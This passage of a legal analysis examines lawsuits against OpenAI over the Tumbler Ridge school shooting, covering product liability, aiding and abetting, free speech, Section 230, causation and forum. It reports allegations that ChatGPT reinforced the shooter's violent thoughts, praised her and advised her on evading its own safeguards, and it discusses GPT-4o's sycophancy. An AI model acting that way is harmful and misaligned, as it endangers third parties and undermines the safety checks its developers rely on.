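Maya Gebala's complaint calls the attack "an entirely foreseeable result of deliberate design choices by OpenAI", Michigan Public reported. It blames GPT-4o, a model OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2024, and alleges that the company built it to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts" rather than challenge them or direct people to real-world help. The September plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT induced the shooter to carry out the attack, according to The Guardian (2026).

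Inducement will be hard to prove. If Follman is right, Van Rootselaar was already asking about mass killings by June 2025, and she may well have brought the idea to ChatGPT herself. But the plaintiffs don't have to show that the chatbot gave her the idea. In California, a defendant's product or conduct generally only has to be a substantial factor in causing the harm, and strengthening an intention she already had could qualify.

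The complaint's focus on GPT-4o may also be a problem for the plaintiffs. In August 2025 OpenAI made the newer GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, and it soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users only. Some of the most damaging replies that Mother Jones quoted date from September 2025 or later. If GPT-5 wrote them, the plaintiffs would need to show that it had the same flaws as GPT-4o.

### Whether the design was defective

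Product liability appeals to plaintiffs because it is strict, meaning they don't have to prove the manufacturer was careless. They don't have to be customers either. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a driver lost control of her car, allegedly because its drive shaft had come loose, and hit another vehicle. The California Supreme Court allowed claims on behalf of the people in the other vehicle. The students and staff in Tumbler Ridge could therefore sue over a defect in ChatGPT even if none of them had ever used it. Unlike in *Elmore*, a person deliberately shot the victims, so the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of misuse.

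In California, a plaintiff can show that a product's design is defective under either of two tests, which the state's supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

Under the consumer expectations test, a product's design is defective if using the product in a foreseeable way is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The court limited this test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) to cases that people can judge from everyday experience. Anyone can say that a car should not explode at a stoplight, but few people know how its frame should hold up in a particular collision.

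The plaintiffs would say that everyday experience is enough to judge that a chatbot should not encourage a would-be killer. OpenAI could reply that only experts can say how well a language model can distinguish a teenager planning a massacre from one writing a horror story. The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument about the crudest replies, such as the one telling Van Rootselaar that she could "still be twisted". A general tendency to agree with users is harder to judge from everyday experience.

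The other test weighs risks against benefits. If the plaintiffs show that the design contributed to their injuries, OpenAI must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which helps the plaintiffs a great deal. The jury can consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost. For example, a chatbot that ended every conversation about violence would be of little use to a crime novelist.

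The plaintiffs have some evidence that a safer design was feasible. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too eager to please, and acknowledged that the update could fuel anger and reinforce negative emotions. That suggests OpenAI understood the danger and could reduce it. However, OpenAI withdrew the update weeks before it banned Van Rootselaar's first account, so it can argue that it had already fixed the problem.

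In a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, alleges another defect in ChatGPT. She argues that OpenAI should have built in guardrails to alert someone when police may need to investigate a specific plan, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

This theory would treat the failure to alert the police as a design flaw. That might help the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs avoid the rule that people usually have no duty to protect strangers, but for the same reason Corley might treat it as a relabelled duty-to-warn claim. The theory fits the first account poorly, because OpenAI's software flagged that account. It fits the second better, since no warning about it seems to have reached anyone who recognised the user.

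Some of the possible defects depend more on ChatGPT's words than others, which matters when OpenAI argues that the plaintiffs are really suing over speech.

| Possible defect | Where it comes from | Does it depend on what ChatGPT wrote? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing violent thoughts | Gebala's complaint | Yes |
| Failing to interrupt users or direct them to help | Gebala's complaint | Partly, since the software could end a conversation without giving any advice |
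| Letting people return after a ban for violent misuse | The change to ChatGPT that the April plaintiffs want the court to order | No |
| Having no automatic way to alert someone to a planned attack | Joshi's suit | Mostly no, since the user's words could trigger the alert |

### Failure to warn about the product

In product liability, failure to warn means failing to tell people about a product's dangers, which is different from the alleged failure to call the RCMP. A manufacturer must warn of dangers it knows about, or could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available, if ordinary users would not recognise them. For ChatGPT, this would presumably mean warning users, and the parents of younger users, that long conversations can reinforce violent or delusional thinking.

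Joshi's suit lists failure to warn separately from defective design, according to Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026). Edelson PC's list of the April claims uses only the broader heading "product liability", which can cover both.

A warning about ChatGPT's effects on a user's thinking probably would not have stopped Van Rootselaar, who, according to Follman, was getting advice from ChatGPT on evading its own safeguards. Her mother might have acted on a warning, but only if she knew how her daughter was using ChatGPT, and she can no longer testify about that. A general notice about chatbots would not have told people at the school that a particular former student was dangerous. They needed a warning about Van Rootselaar, which returns to the question of whether OpenAI had a duty to give one.

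### Aiding and abetting

Under California law, someone aids and abets a wrong if they know that another person is committing it and give substantial assistance or encouragement. A defendant who gives substantial assistance can also be liable if its own conduct breached a duty to the victim, but that depends on the disputed question of duty. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeal court held that the defendant must actually know about the specific wrong. The plaintiff's allegation that banks knew their customers were doing something illegal was too vague.

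This is difficult for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs because OpenAI employees read the chats on the attacker's first account, but much of ChatGPT's reported encouragement came on her second. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence that someone at the company knew what was happening on the second account, or that ChatGPT kept helping her on the first after the reviewers had understood the danger.

The plaintiffs might argue that ChatGPT's own processing of the messages counts as OpenAI's knowledge. That would be a big step, since courts normally base a company's knowledge on what its employees and other human agents know. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars AI developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't seem to treat whatever a chatbot processes as something its developer knows.

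OpenAI's silence about Van Rootselaar is unlikely to count as assistance either. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, arguing that the companies had aided and abetted the attack by letting the group use their platforms and recommending its content. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It found that the companies had treated the group much like any other user and had no special link to the attack. Failing to remove the group's supporters was not enough, particularly since the companies had no independent duty to do so.

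*Taamneh* interpreted a federal law on international terrorism, so it does not control what aiding and abetting means in California. Corley may still find it persuasive because the justices relied on principles that many states share. The plaintiffs can distinguish it by pointing to ChatGPT's replies. Twitter carried messages between people and ranked them, whereas ChatGPT reportedly told a user fantasising about violence to be "clever about it". If a human employee had written that while knowing what the user planned, the case for aiding and abetting would be quite strong.

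*Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), one of the decisions behind *Taamneh*, helps the plaintiffs on another point. A federal appeals court held a woman liable for a murder her partner committed during a burglary. She had not known about the killing, but for years she had kept the books for what she knew was a criminal business, and violence was a foreseeable part of it. By the same reasoning, the plaintiffs would not need to show that OpenAI knew which school Van Rootselaar would attack. Unlike the woman in *Halberstam*, who kept helping, OpenAI closed the account its reviewers had read.

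Joshi's suit does not claim aiding and abetting. Its claims include battery, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to Reason. OpenAI's defence in that case would also be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge. JBizNews' *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged ChatGPT Role in Florida State University Mass Shooting* reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said ChatGPT had given the Florida gunman factual answers based on public information and had not encouraged violence. Reason similarly argues that the chatbot gave neutral answers to questions that did not obviously reveal a plan to kill. This defence is sensible when someone asks when a student union is busiest, but it works much less well for praise or for advice on getting round safeguards.

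Florida's attorney general has taken the idea of a chatbot as an accomplice further by opening a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT advised the gunman. A prosecutor would normally have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so OpenAI could avoid criminal charges and still lose a civil case. The attorney general also sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. Rinkerman (2026), a lawyer writing for George Mason University, calls this the first such suit led by a state. Like the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, Florida is trying to hold both Altman and his company responsible.

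### Whether ChatGPT is a product

The claims about design and warnings depend on treating ChatGPT as a product. The main obstacle is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating what they had picked. The federal appeals court for California ruled against them, reasoning that the physical book was a product but the ideas and expression in it were not. The judges contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass, and suggested that faulty software might be a product too.

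ChatGPT is like the compass in that it is software people use as a tool, and like the encyclopedia in that the alleged harm came through words. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, dealt with this problem in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. Conway ruled that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

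Conway's distinction makes sense for a missing age check but is hard to apply to a chatbot's tone. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to agree with people, one could call its agreeableness a design choice or call each agreeable sentence an expression. The plaintiffs would have a stronger argument about how easy it was to return after a ban, because that alleged defect would be the same whatever ChatGPT wrote.

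Conway also let Garcia pursue Google. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025) explains that Google could be liable as a component maker because it allegedly participated substantially in integrating its models into the app. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs don't need that theory.

*Garcia* does not bind Corley, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court had reviewed Conway's reasoning. Judges in California have disagreed on a similar question, whether social media platforms are products. Carolyn Kuhl, a state judge in Los Angeles, decided in October 2023 that they were not, but let negligence claims over their design continue. A month later Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Corley's own district, considered the platforms feature by feature rather than as a whole. She allowed product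 claims over some features, including weak parental controls. If Corley does the same, claims over some of the alleged defects in ChatGPT could survive while others fail.

Another court may decide whether ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February a California state court ordered twelve cases against OpenAI to be coordinated under one judge. The Tumbler Ridge suits are in federal court and are not part of this group. But whether ChatGPT is a product is also a question of state law, so Corley would probably take a California judge's ruling seriously.

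One of the cases named in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) is especially similar to the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. First County Bank is suing on behalf of the estate of a woman whose son killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Like the victims at the school, she was harmed by a user, whereas many of the other cases concern harm to users themselves.

Emily Lyons has brought a related suit in the same federal district as the Tumbler Ridge cases, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in a way that deluded the son. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it in favour of the state proceedings. He decided only that the two cases could run at the same time, although the headline of Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* might suggest that Lyons had won on the substance of her claims.

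### The First Amendment defence

The First Amendment limits the government's power over speech. It can also limit private lawsuits over speech, because a court uses government power when it orders someone to pay damages. OpenAI's comparison of chatbot conversations to books and video games, which McIntyre reported, relies on that protection.

The comparison with games has good precedent. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It held that games communicate ideas, as books and films do, and that they don't lose First Amendment protection by being interactive. *James v. Meow Media* (2002) is even closer on its facts. After a 14-year-old killed three girls at a Kentucky school, their parents sued companies whose games, films and websites had allegedly influenced him. A federal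 appeals court rejected their claims, partly because liability would raise serious First Amendment problems.

If Corley accepts the comparison, most claims about ChatGPT's answers could fail. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, published by AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that the First Amendment does protect chatbots' output. On this view, plaintiffs would have to meet the Supreme Court's test for incitement from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), under which speech advocating violence loses protection only if it is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Replies written months before an attack would rarely count as incitement.

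The comparison to a book has a weakness, because ChatGPT writes each reply for one person who has explained what they want, whereas an author finishes a book without knowing who will read it. When someone uploads a photo of a gun part and gets help improving the part, the exchange looks more like private advice than a published work.

In *Garcia*, Character Technologies made much the same argument as OpenAI. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), it argued that the First Amendment bars holding media and technology companies liable for allegedly harmful speech. It also compared its chatbots to video game characters. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage".

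People have read too much into that sentence. The title of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) implies a final decision, but Conway left the question open. She also held that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to the Associated Press report republished by MTSU's Free Speech Center. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes her as clearly uncomfortable with the subject and the First Amendment part of her ruling as weird. The criticism is fair, since it is odd to recognise a right to receive speech without deciding whether the chatbots' output is speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, supported an early appeal in a *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but Conway refused to allow one in July 2025.

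Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi told the Florida court that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI's conduct. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can likewise argue that they are suing over how OpenAI built and ran a product, which would not require Corley to decide whether ChatGPT's output is speech. They have support from *Weirum*, the radio contest case, in which the California Supreme Court refused to excuse the station just because it had created the danger with words.

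The best precedent for the aiding and abetting claim is probably *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A contract killer had followed a book called *Hit Man* in murdering three people, and the victims' families sued its publisher. A federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher from the suit, even though its product was a book. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers, and OpenAI will not concede that. The plaintiffs could therefore overcome a First Amendment defense and still lose because they can't prove what OpenAI knew or intended.

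The defence is much less useful against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. A duty to do so would not restrict what ChatGPT can write, although some users might say less if they knew the company could report them. The defence also has little to do with the claim that OpenAI failed to keep banned users out.

### Section 230

Technology companies often rely on another defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The 1996 law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a reader libels a neighbour in the comments under a news story, for example, the neighbour can sue the reader but generally not the website. It is unclear whether OpenAI has invoked Section 230 in the Tumbler Ridge cases. Joshi's suit challenges the defence in advance, according to JBizNews.

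Section 230 would be a poor fit for ChatGPT's answers, because it does not protect content that a company helped to create, and ChatGPT composes its own replies. OpenAI could argue that the replies derive from users' prompts and from text that other people wrote, but a newspaper reporter who works from what other people say still writes the article. The law's two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it should not protect the output of generative AI. Their opinion does not bind a court, but it fits the wording of the law.

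Claims about design can also avoid Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a high-speed car crash sued the company behind Snapchat, alleging that a feature showing users' speed had encouraged reckless driving. The federal appeals court for California let the case continue because the parents were suing Snap for designing a dangerous product, not for publishing someone else's message. Corley has to follow that decision. In the state litigation over social media, Kuhl has also rejected Meta's argument that Section 230 bars the claims. When Meta raised the argument again, in a *Minute Order* (2026) she referred the company to her earlier ruling.

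OpenAI may have a tactical reason not to invoke Section 230. To do so, it would have to argue that ChatGPT's replies are information provided by someone else, which would be hard to reconcile with any claim that they are OpenAI's own protected speech. It could reduce the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive the replies, as Character Technologies did in *Garcia*.

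## Whether a warning would have prevented the attack

Even if OpenAI had a duty to call the police, the plaintiffs have to show that a call would probably have prevented the shooting. The RCMP would have had to identify the user, take the report seriously, and act in a way that still kept guns away from her eight months later. The plaintiffs have good evidence that the police could have found her. It is much less clear that the police would have stopped her, because officers had once taken guns from her home and the owner got them back.

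### Whether the police would have found her

Van Rootselaar used several surnames, which could have slowed the police. On the day of the attack, officers heard the names Jesse Jacobs and Jesse Vanrootselaar and thought there might be two shooters, according to CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). But they were responding to a massacre. With a few days to check a name or an email address, the RCMP would very probably have found her, because the town has 2,400 people and officers had already been to her home.

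A greater risk is that the report would never have reached those officers. OpenAI had no ready way to contact the RCMP. Court documents show that even after the shooting, some of OpenAI's information reached investigators through the FBI, which told them on 15 February that the company had located two accounts. Warnings sent through the FBI can get lost. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI that Nikolas Cruz might attack a school, but it did not pass the tip to its Miami office. Forty days later, Cruz killed 17 people at his former high school in Parkland, Florida.

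Canadian police have sometimes acted very quickly on warnings. Shaw Local (2015) reported that a tip from the public led police in Halifax, Nova Scotia, to arrest two people over a planned mass killing, and that a third suspect shot himself after officers surrounded his home. But that attack was set for the next day, whereas OpenAI's information in June 2025 apparently included no date.

A case in British Columbia took longer. In March 2026 the RCMP arrested a student there over online threats that police in Louisville, Kentucky, had started investigating in July 2025, paNOW reported. That interval of roughly eight months is about as long as the one between OpenAI's review and the shooting. But the delay may have been on the American side, so the case doesn't show that the RCMP would have been slow to act on a report about Van Rootselaar.

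### What the police already knew

The RCMP said officers had visited Van Rootselaar several times over her mental health and had sometimes taken her into custody for assessment, according to Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history* (2026). In 2023 she set a fire at home after taking psychedelic mushrooms, and spent weeks in treatment in Prince George. Police last went to the home in the spring of 2025, over concerns that included self-harm. OpenAI's software flagged her account within a few months of that visit.

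This history helps the plaintiffs. OpenAI's reviewers did not know the user, but a local officer could have connected the chats to a teenager with a record of crises and guns in the house, which would have made the same messages look much more alarming.

OpenAI can reply that the police knew nearly all of this without its help and still did not prevent the attack. But the chats would have added important information, because the publicly known police visits were mostly about the danger Van Rootselaar posed to herself, while Follman reports that she was asking ChatGPT about mass killings at a particular mall.

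### What officers could have done

Arresting her would have been difficult, because describing a massacre to a chatbot is not clearly a crime in Canada. Officers had other options, but some of them would have expired long before February.

| Measure | What it required | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the family to move the guns | The owner's agreement | As long as the owner kept to it |
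| Taking her to a doctor under British Columbia's Mental Health Act | An apparent mental disorder and behaviour likely to endanger her or others | 48 hours on one doctor's certificate, a month on two, then renewals |
| An emergency order banning her from having guns | A judge's agreement that she was dangerous | 30 days |
| Seizing guns on safety grounds, then asking a judge to keep them | Reasonable grounds to think the person should not have them | Up to five years, if the judge also bans possession |

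The Mental Health Act lets officers rely on information from other people, so they could have used the chats. North Shore News described a woman in Prince George whom police apprehended under the Act and doctors kept in hospital for 30 days. A 30-day stay starting in June 2025 would have ended that summer. It could still have prevented the attack if it had led to effective treatment, but Van Rootselaar's earlier stays evidently had not been enough.

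Anyone can apply for an emergency order, but it has the same weakness. The Government of Canada's *When an emergency prohibition order is made against you* says gun owners will get their weapons back as soon as possible once the order expires.

A longer ban would have covered February 2026. Under section 117.05 of Canada's Criminal Code, police who seize a person's guns on safety grounds have 30 days to apply for a hearing on what happens to the guns. If the judge finds that the person's possession of guns would endanger anyone, the police do not have to return them.

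Judges sometimes refuse to let police keep guns they have seized. Law360 Canada's *Section 117.05 firearms hearing* discusses a woman named Dupree, whose guns police took after her doctor called them about her suicidal thoughts. The court found no basis for keeping the guns. Dupree had no criminal record, was in therapy and had threatened nobody. The argument for keeping guns away from Van Rootselaar would have been far stronger if a judge had seen chats about killing people in a mall.

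Van Rootselaar probably did not own the guns. She was 17 in June 2025, and her minor's licence had expired in 2024. Her mother, Jennifer Jacobs, had a valid licence. A gun ban on the daughter alone would have left the mother's guns in the house, although Canadian courts can also restrict the guns of someone who lives with a banned person.

The plaintiffs' best argument may be that officers could have shown Jacobs the chats and asked her to get the guns out of the house, which would have needed no judge or doctor. Many parents would have agreed at once. But Jacobs had kept guns at home after the fire and the hospital stay. In August 2024 she posted a photo of a full gun cabinet and wrote that it was time for target practice, according to CFJC Today's *Guns in photo posted by Tumbler Ridge shooter's mother were legal* (2026). Nobody can ask her whether she would have agreed, because her daughter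 killed her.

### The guns that police seized and returned

Global News (2026) reported that, the day after the attack, officials said police had seized guns from the home "a couple of years ago" and the owner had petitioned a court and got them back. Elenore Sturko, a former RCMP officer who sits in the provincial legislature, told CJDC TV that owners have a legal right to apply to get seized guns back. Neither the owner's name nor the court's reasons are public.

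When the authorities returned the guns could matter more than anything else in this part of the case. A relative told The Globe and Mail that it was roughly a month before the shooting. If that is right, the authorities still had the guns in June 2025, and a referral could have given the RCMP a strong reason to oppose returning them, without officers having to search for anything. If the guns had already been returned by June, the police would have had to seize them again.

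Some evidence suggests the seized guns were returned earlier. Jacobs's photo from August 2024 appears to include an SKS, the type of semi-automatic rifle that the FBI says Van Rootselaar planned to use. The FBI also alleges that around August 2025 she claimed to have stolen guns from the family safe. But police may have seized the SKS after Jacobs took the photo, and they may have left other guns in the safe.

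Court records have not cleared this up. Melissa Gillespie, the chief judge of British Columbia's Provincial Court, wrote in February that the Dawson Creek and Tumbler Ridge registries had no formal written application from Jacobs about the seized guns, CFJC Today reported. She added that there were "no adult records" concerning Van Rootselaar and seized firearms. The court case may still have happened, because somebody else may have owned the guns, and any records about Van Rootselaar from before she turned 18 in August 2025 would be youth records.

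### Conflicting accounts of the rifle

It is also disputed whether Van Rootselaar used one of the returned guns at the school. B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), issued on 13 February, says the force had never seized the main gun used there and did not know where it came from. It also says police had never seized the shotgun believed to have killed the two people at the home. If both statements are right, the returned guns may have had little to do with the deaths.

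The FBI's account suggests the opposite. The Canadian Press' *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026) describes messages in which Van Rootselaar allegedly planned a mass killing with an SKS that police had confiscated and returned. Then, on 24 November, Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported an allegation that the RCMP had returned a gun she used in the shooting.

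The RCMP had the rifle when it made its statement and should have been able to check its records of seized guns, which is a good reason to believe the statement. But it made the statement only three days after the attack, and the rifle may have been difficult to trace because somebody had modified it and owners outside Quebec do not have to register ordinary rifles. The FBI's version depends heavily on what a teenager told an online friend. Van Rootselaar may have been mistaken about the gun's history, or chosen a different gun on the day. Police found two guns at the school, so she may also have brought the returned SKS but mainly used the other.

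If the RCMP returned the rifle, OpenAI will probably say that the police made the decisive mistake, with more information than the company ever had. The plaintiffs can answer that the police hadn't seen the chats, which is a good answer if they returned the rifle after June 2025 but a much weaker one if they returned it earlier. If the police never knew about the rifle, OpenAI can argue instead that, even after a warning, officers might have taken every gun they knew of and missed the rifle.

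### The charge against James Cody Bryant

According to *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy suspect James Bryant pleads not guilty in U.S. court* (Owen, 2026), the FBI's account comes from the criminal case against Bryant, who goes by Melody and uses female pronouns. On 6 October, US prosecutors announced the charge of conspiracy to murder people in a foreign country.

The FBI alleges that Bryant met Van Rootselaar online about three years ago and spoke with her daily in the six months before the attack. They allegedly began discussing preparations on Discord, a messaging platform, in November 2025. On 6 January, Van Rootselaar allegedly asked whether Bryant would report her for attacking her old school instead of a mall, and Bryant allegedly promised to tell nobody. Bryant also allegedly sent money for a lighter to ignite an explosive device and helped test a livestream. On the day of the attack, she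 allegedly helped Van Rootselaar, who could not drive, start the car, according to The Canadian Press' *New details in extensive FBI account* (2026).

According to The Associated Press' *Washington resident charged with conspiracy in Canada school shooting pleads not guilty* (2026), Bryant's lawyer, Greg Murphy, has stressed that she sometimes tried to talk Van Rootselaar out of it, and investigators accept that she did. A judge refused her bail on 13 October. A grand jury then indicted her, which means only that it found probable cause to proceed. She pleaded not guilty on 22 October. The court set her trial for 21 December, but the Associated Press expected a delay.

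### Whether she would have found another way

If the messages are genuine, they help both sides of the civil cases. They suggest that Van Rootselaar was persistent. She allegedly hid the stolen guns in her room, persuaded someone to buy ammunition for her and built an explosive device. She might therefore have found other weapons after a police visit, just as she opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI closed the first.

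But her plan could have failed at several points. She needed help to start a car, and the day before the attack she allegedly told Bryant that she did not want to go ahead unless she was certain someone would livestream it. A police visit in June 2025 would also have come before the alleged theft from the safe, when Jacobs could still have moved the guns.

Van Rootselaar had apparently not chosen the school by June 2025. The Canadian Press reports that in August she was comparing malls, big stores and a college in Dawson Creek, and said she wanted to avoid a school. OpenAI could argue that a warning in June would not have pointed the police to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. That matters for whether the victims were identifiable, but much less for causation, because taking away her guns would have protected the school even if the police didn't know it was a target.

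A warning in the autumn would probably have been more likely to work than one in June, because by autumn, according to the FBI, a search of the shooter's bedroom would have turned up stolen guns. To rely on this, the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI should have noticed the shooter's second account.

### How the law treats several causes

Under the "substantial factor" test for causation, which the California Supreme Court endorsed in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a defendant's conduct has to be more than a remote or trivial factor in the harm, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. OpenAI could therefore be liable even if Van Rootselaar, Bryant or the RCMP contributed more. It can win by showing that the same harm would have happened even if it had given a warning, because its silence would then ordinarily not count as a substantial factor.

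*Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001) shows how difficult it can be for crime victims to prove causation. Three men attacked Marianne Saelzler while she was delivering a package to an apartment complex with broken gates and a history of violence. She argued that better security would have prevented the attack. The California Supreme Court ruled against her because nobody had identified the attackers, who might have been tenants with a right to be inside. Showing that guards or working gates might have helped was not enough. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs at least know who the attacker was and a good deal about how she prepared.

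California courts have generally refused to compensate people for losing a chance of avoiding harm. If a warning would have had a 40% chance of preventing the attack, the plaintiffs would recover nothing on this claim, rather than 40% of their damages. The claim is therefore harder to prove if it depends on several steps. If a jury thought each of four steps was 80% likely, assuming the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be only about 41%. At 85% each, it would be about 52%, just over the 50% the plaintiffs must exceed.

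Jurors rarely calculate like this, and the police also had more than one way to prevent the attack. If officers had tried three measures, each with an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would have been about 66%. The measures would not have been independent, since all of them required officers who took the report seriously. Still, the plaintiffs don't have to prove which measure the police would have used, or that Van Rootselaar would never have hurt anyone. If police had disrupted her plans and she had later attacked a mall in another town, the people in the school would have escaped this harm.

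OpenAI might also argue that her crime was a superseding cause, a later event so independent that it ends the responsibility of anyone who was careless earlier. A deliberate crime can have that effect, but generally not when the danger of such a crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), a construction firm left a bulldozer unlocked on a hill near San Diego. Young men started it but could not stop it, and it crashed through a house below. The California Supreme Court held that their misconduct did not excuse the firm, because a lock was meant to prevent that kind of misconduct.

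If Corley finds that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police about violent users, excusing the company because a user was violent would make little sense. Bryant's alleged help and any mistake by the RCMP would probably not excuse it either. Causation is usually a question for the jury, so Corley is unlikely to dismiss the claim on causation alone. The claims about ChatGPT's design and answers do not depend on what the police would have done.

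OpenAI could still pay much less if a jury also blames other people. Since 1986, a negligent defendant in California has had to pay only its own share of damages for pain and emotional distress, and juries can assign shares of fault to people who are not being sued. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a man sued a bar after he was attacked in its car park. The jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the victim. With the same 20% share, OpenAI would pay $2 million of a $10 million award for emotional harm. On this point, British Columbia law would be better for many of the September plaintiffs, because a blameless victim there can generally collect the full amount from any one wrongdoer.

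OpenAI has already hinted at this kind of argument. In one of its September motions, which Weichel quotes, the company says the shooting implicates "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools". Such an argument could be especially awkward for the province as a plaintiff, because the province runs the health system and contracts with the RCMP for policing.

### Which records could settle it

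| What the plaintiffs need to show | Records that could help |
|---|---|
| Police would have identified Van Rootselaar | The contact details on her first ChatGPT account and RCMP files on earlier visits |
| Officers would have acted | RCMP procedures for reported threats and testimony from local officers |
| The guns would have stayed out of reach | The court file on their return and police records of seized guns |
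| She would not have found another way | Her Discord messages, both ChatGPT accounts, her phone and her laptops |

The RCMP has much of this material. In March a judge ordered OpenAI to give the force the records of both ChatGPT accounts within 14 days, according to court documents described by CFJC Today. The documents also mention efforts to trace several guns, but the public version hides most of the details. B.C. RCMP's *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation and recent announcement* (2026) said in July that the force was still analysing electronic evidence.

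A group of media outlets has gone to court for information about the guns, including those that police seized from the home (The Canadian Press, *Media consortium seeks Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooting documents*, 2026). RCMP Commissioner Mike Duheme wrote in September that the details would stay secret for now because the investigation was still active (Bronskill, *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*, 2026). A coroner's inquest could make some of them public. The dispute over the rifle may be the easiest to resolve, since the RCMP has the gun and can compare it with its records of what it seized and returned.

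## Whether the cases belong in California or British Columbia

Much of the evidence about the guns, the police visits and Van Rootselaar's mental health is in British Columbia. This helps OpenAI with another defence, that an American court should not hear these cases. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reported on 2 September, the day thirty more people sued, that the company wanted the cases moved to Canadian courts. OpenAI made the same argument in the dozens of motions that followed that month.

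The litigation started in Canada. Maya Gebala's parents sued OpenAI in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, a trial court, on 9 March, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Mach's *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (2026) instead lists the plaintiffs as Gebala, her mother and her sister. The plaintiffs accused OpenAI of negligence for putting user engagement ahead of safety, releasing ChatGPT without enough testing and failing to report the shooter. They soon withdrew the suit, and in April their Vancouver lawyers sued again in San Francisco together with Edelson PC.

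OpenAI can argue that a family who first sued in British Columbia must have thought a court there could handle the case. The family can answer that it switched to California within weeks, before either side had put much work into the Canadian suit.

### How forum non conveniens works

Forum non conveniens lets a court dismiss a case it has the power to hear if a court elsewhere is better placed to hear it. The leading American decision is *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981). A small plane crashed in the Scottish Highlands in 1976, killing the pilot and five passengers, all Scottish. Gaynell Reyno, a legal secretary in California whom a court had appointed to represent the passengers' estates, sued the American companies that made the plane and its propellers. She admitted she was suing in the United States because its law was more generous. The US Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision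 to dismiss the case in favour of the Scottish courts.

Under *Piper*, a judge first checks whether an adequate court exists elsewhere, one that can make the defendants answer the claims and offer a real remedy. The judge then weighs private factors, which are practical matters such as getting witnesses to court, and public factors, such as which community has more at stake. The defendant must show that the factors favour dismissal.

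American judges usually give a lot of weight to the plaintiff's choice of court because they assume people sue at home for convenience. The Supreme Court said in *Piper* that this assumption is less reasonable for foreign plaintiffs, so their choice deserves less weight. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs therefore start at a disadvantage in trying to keep their cases in California.

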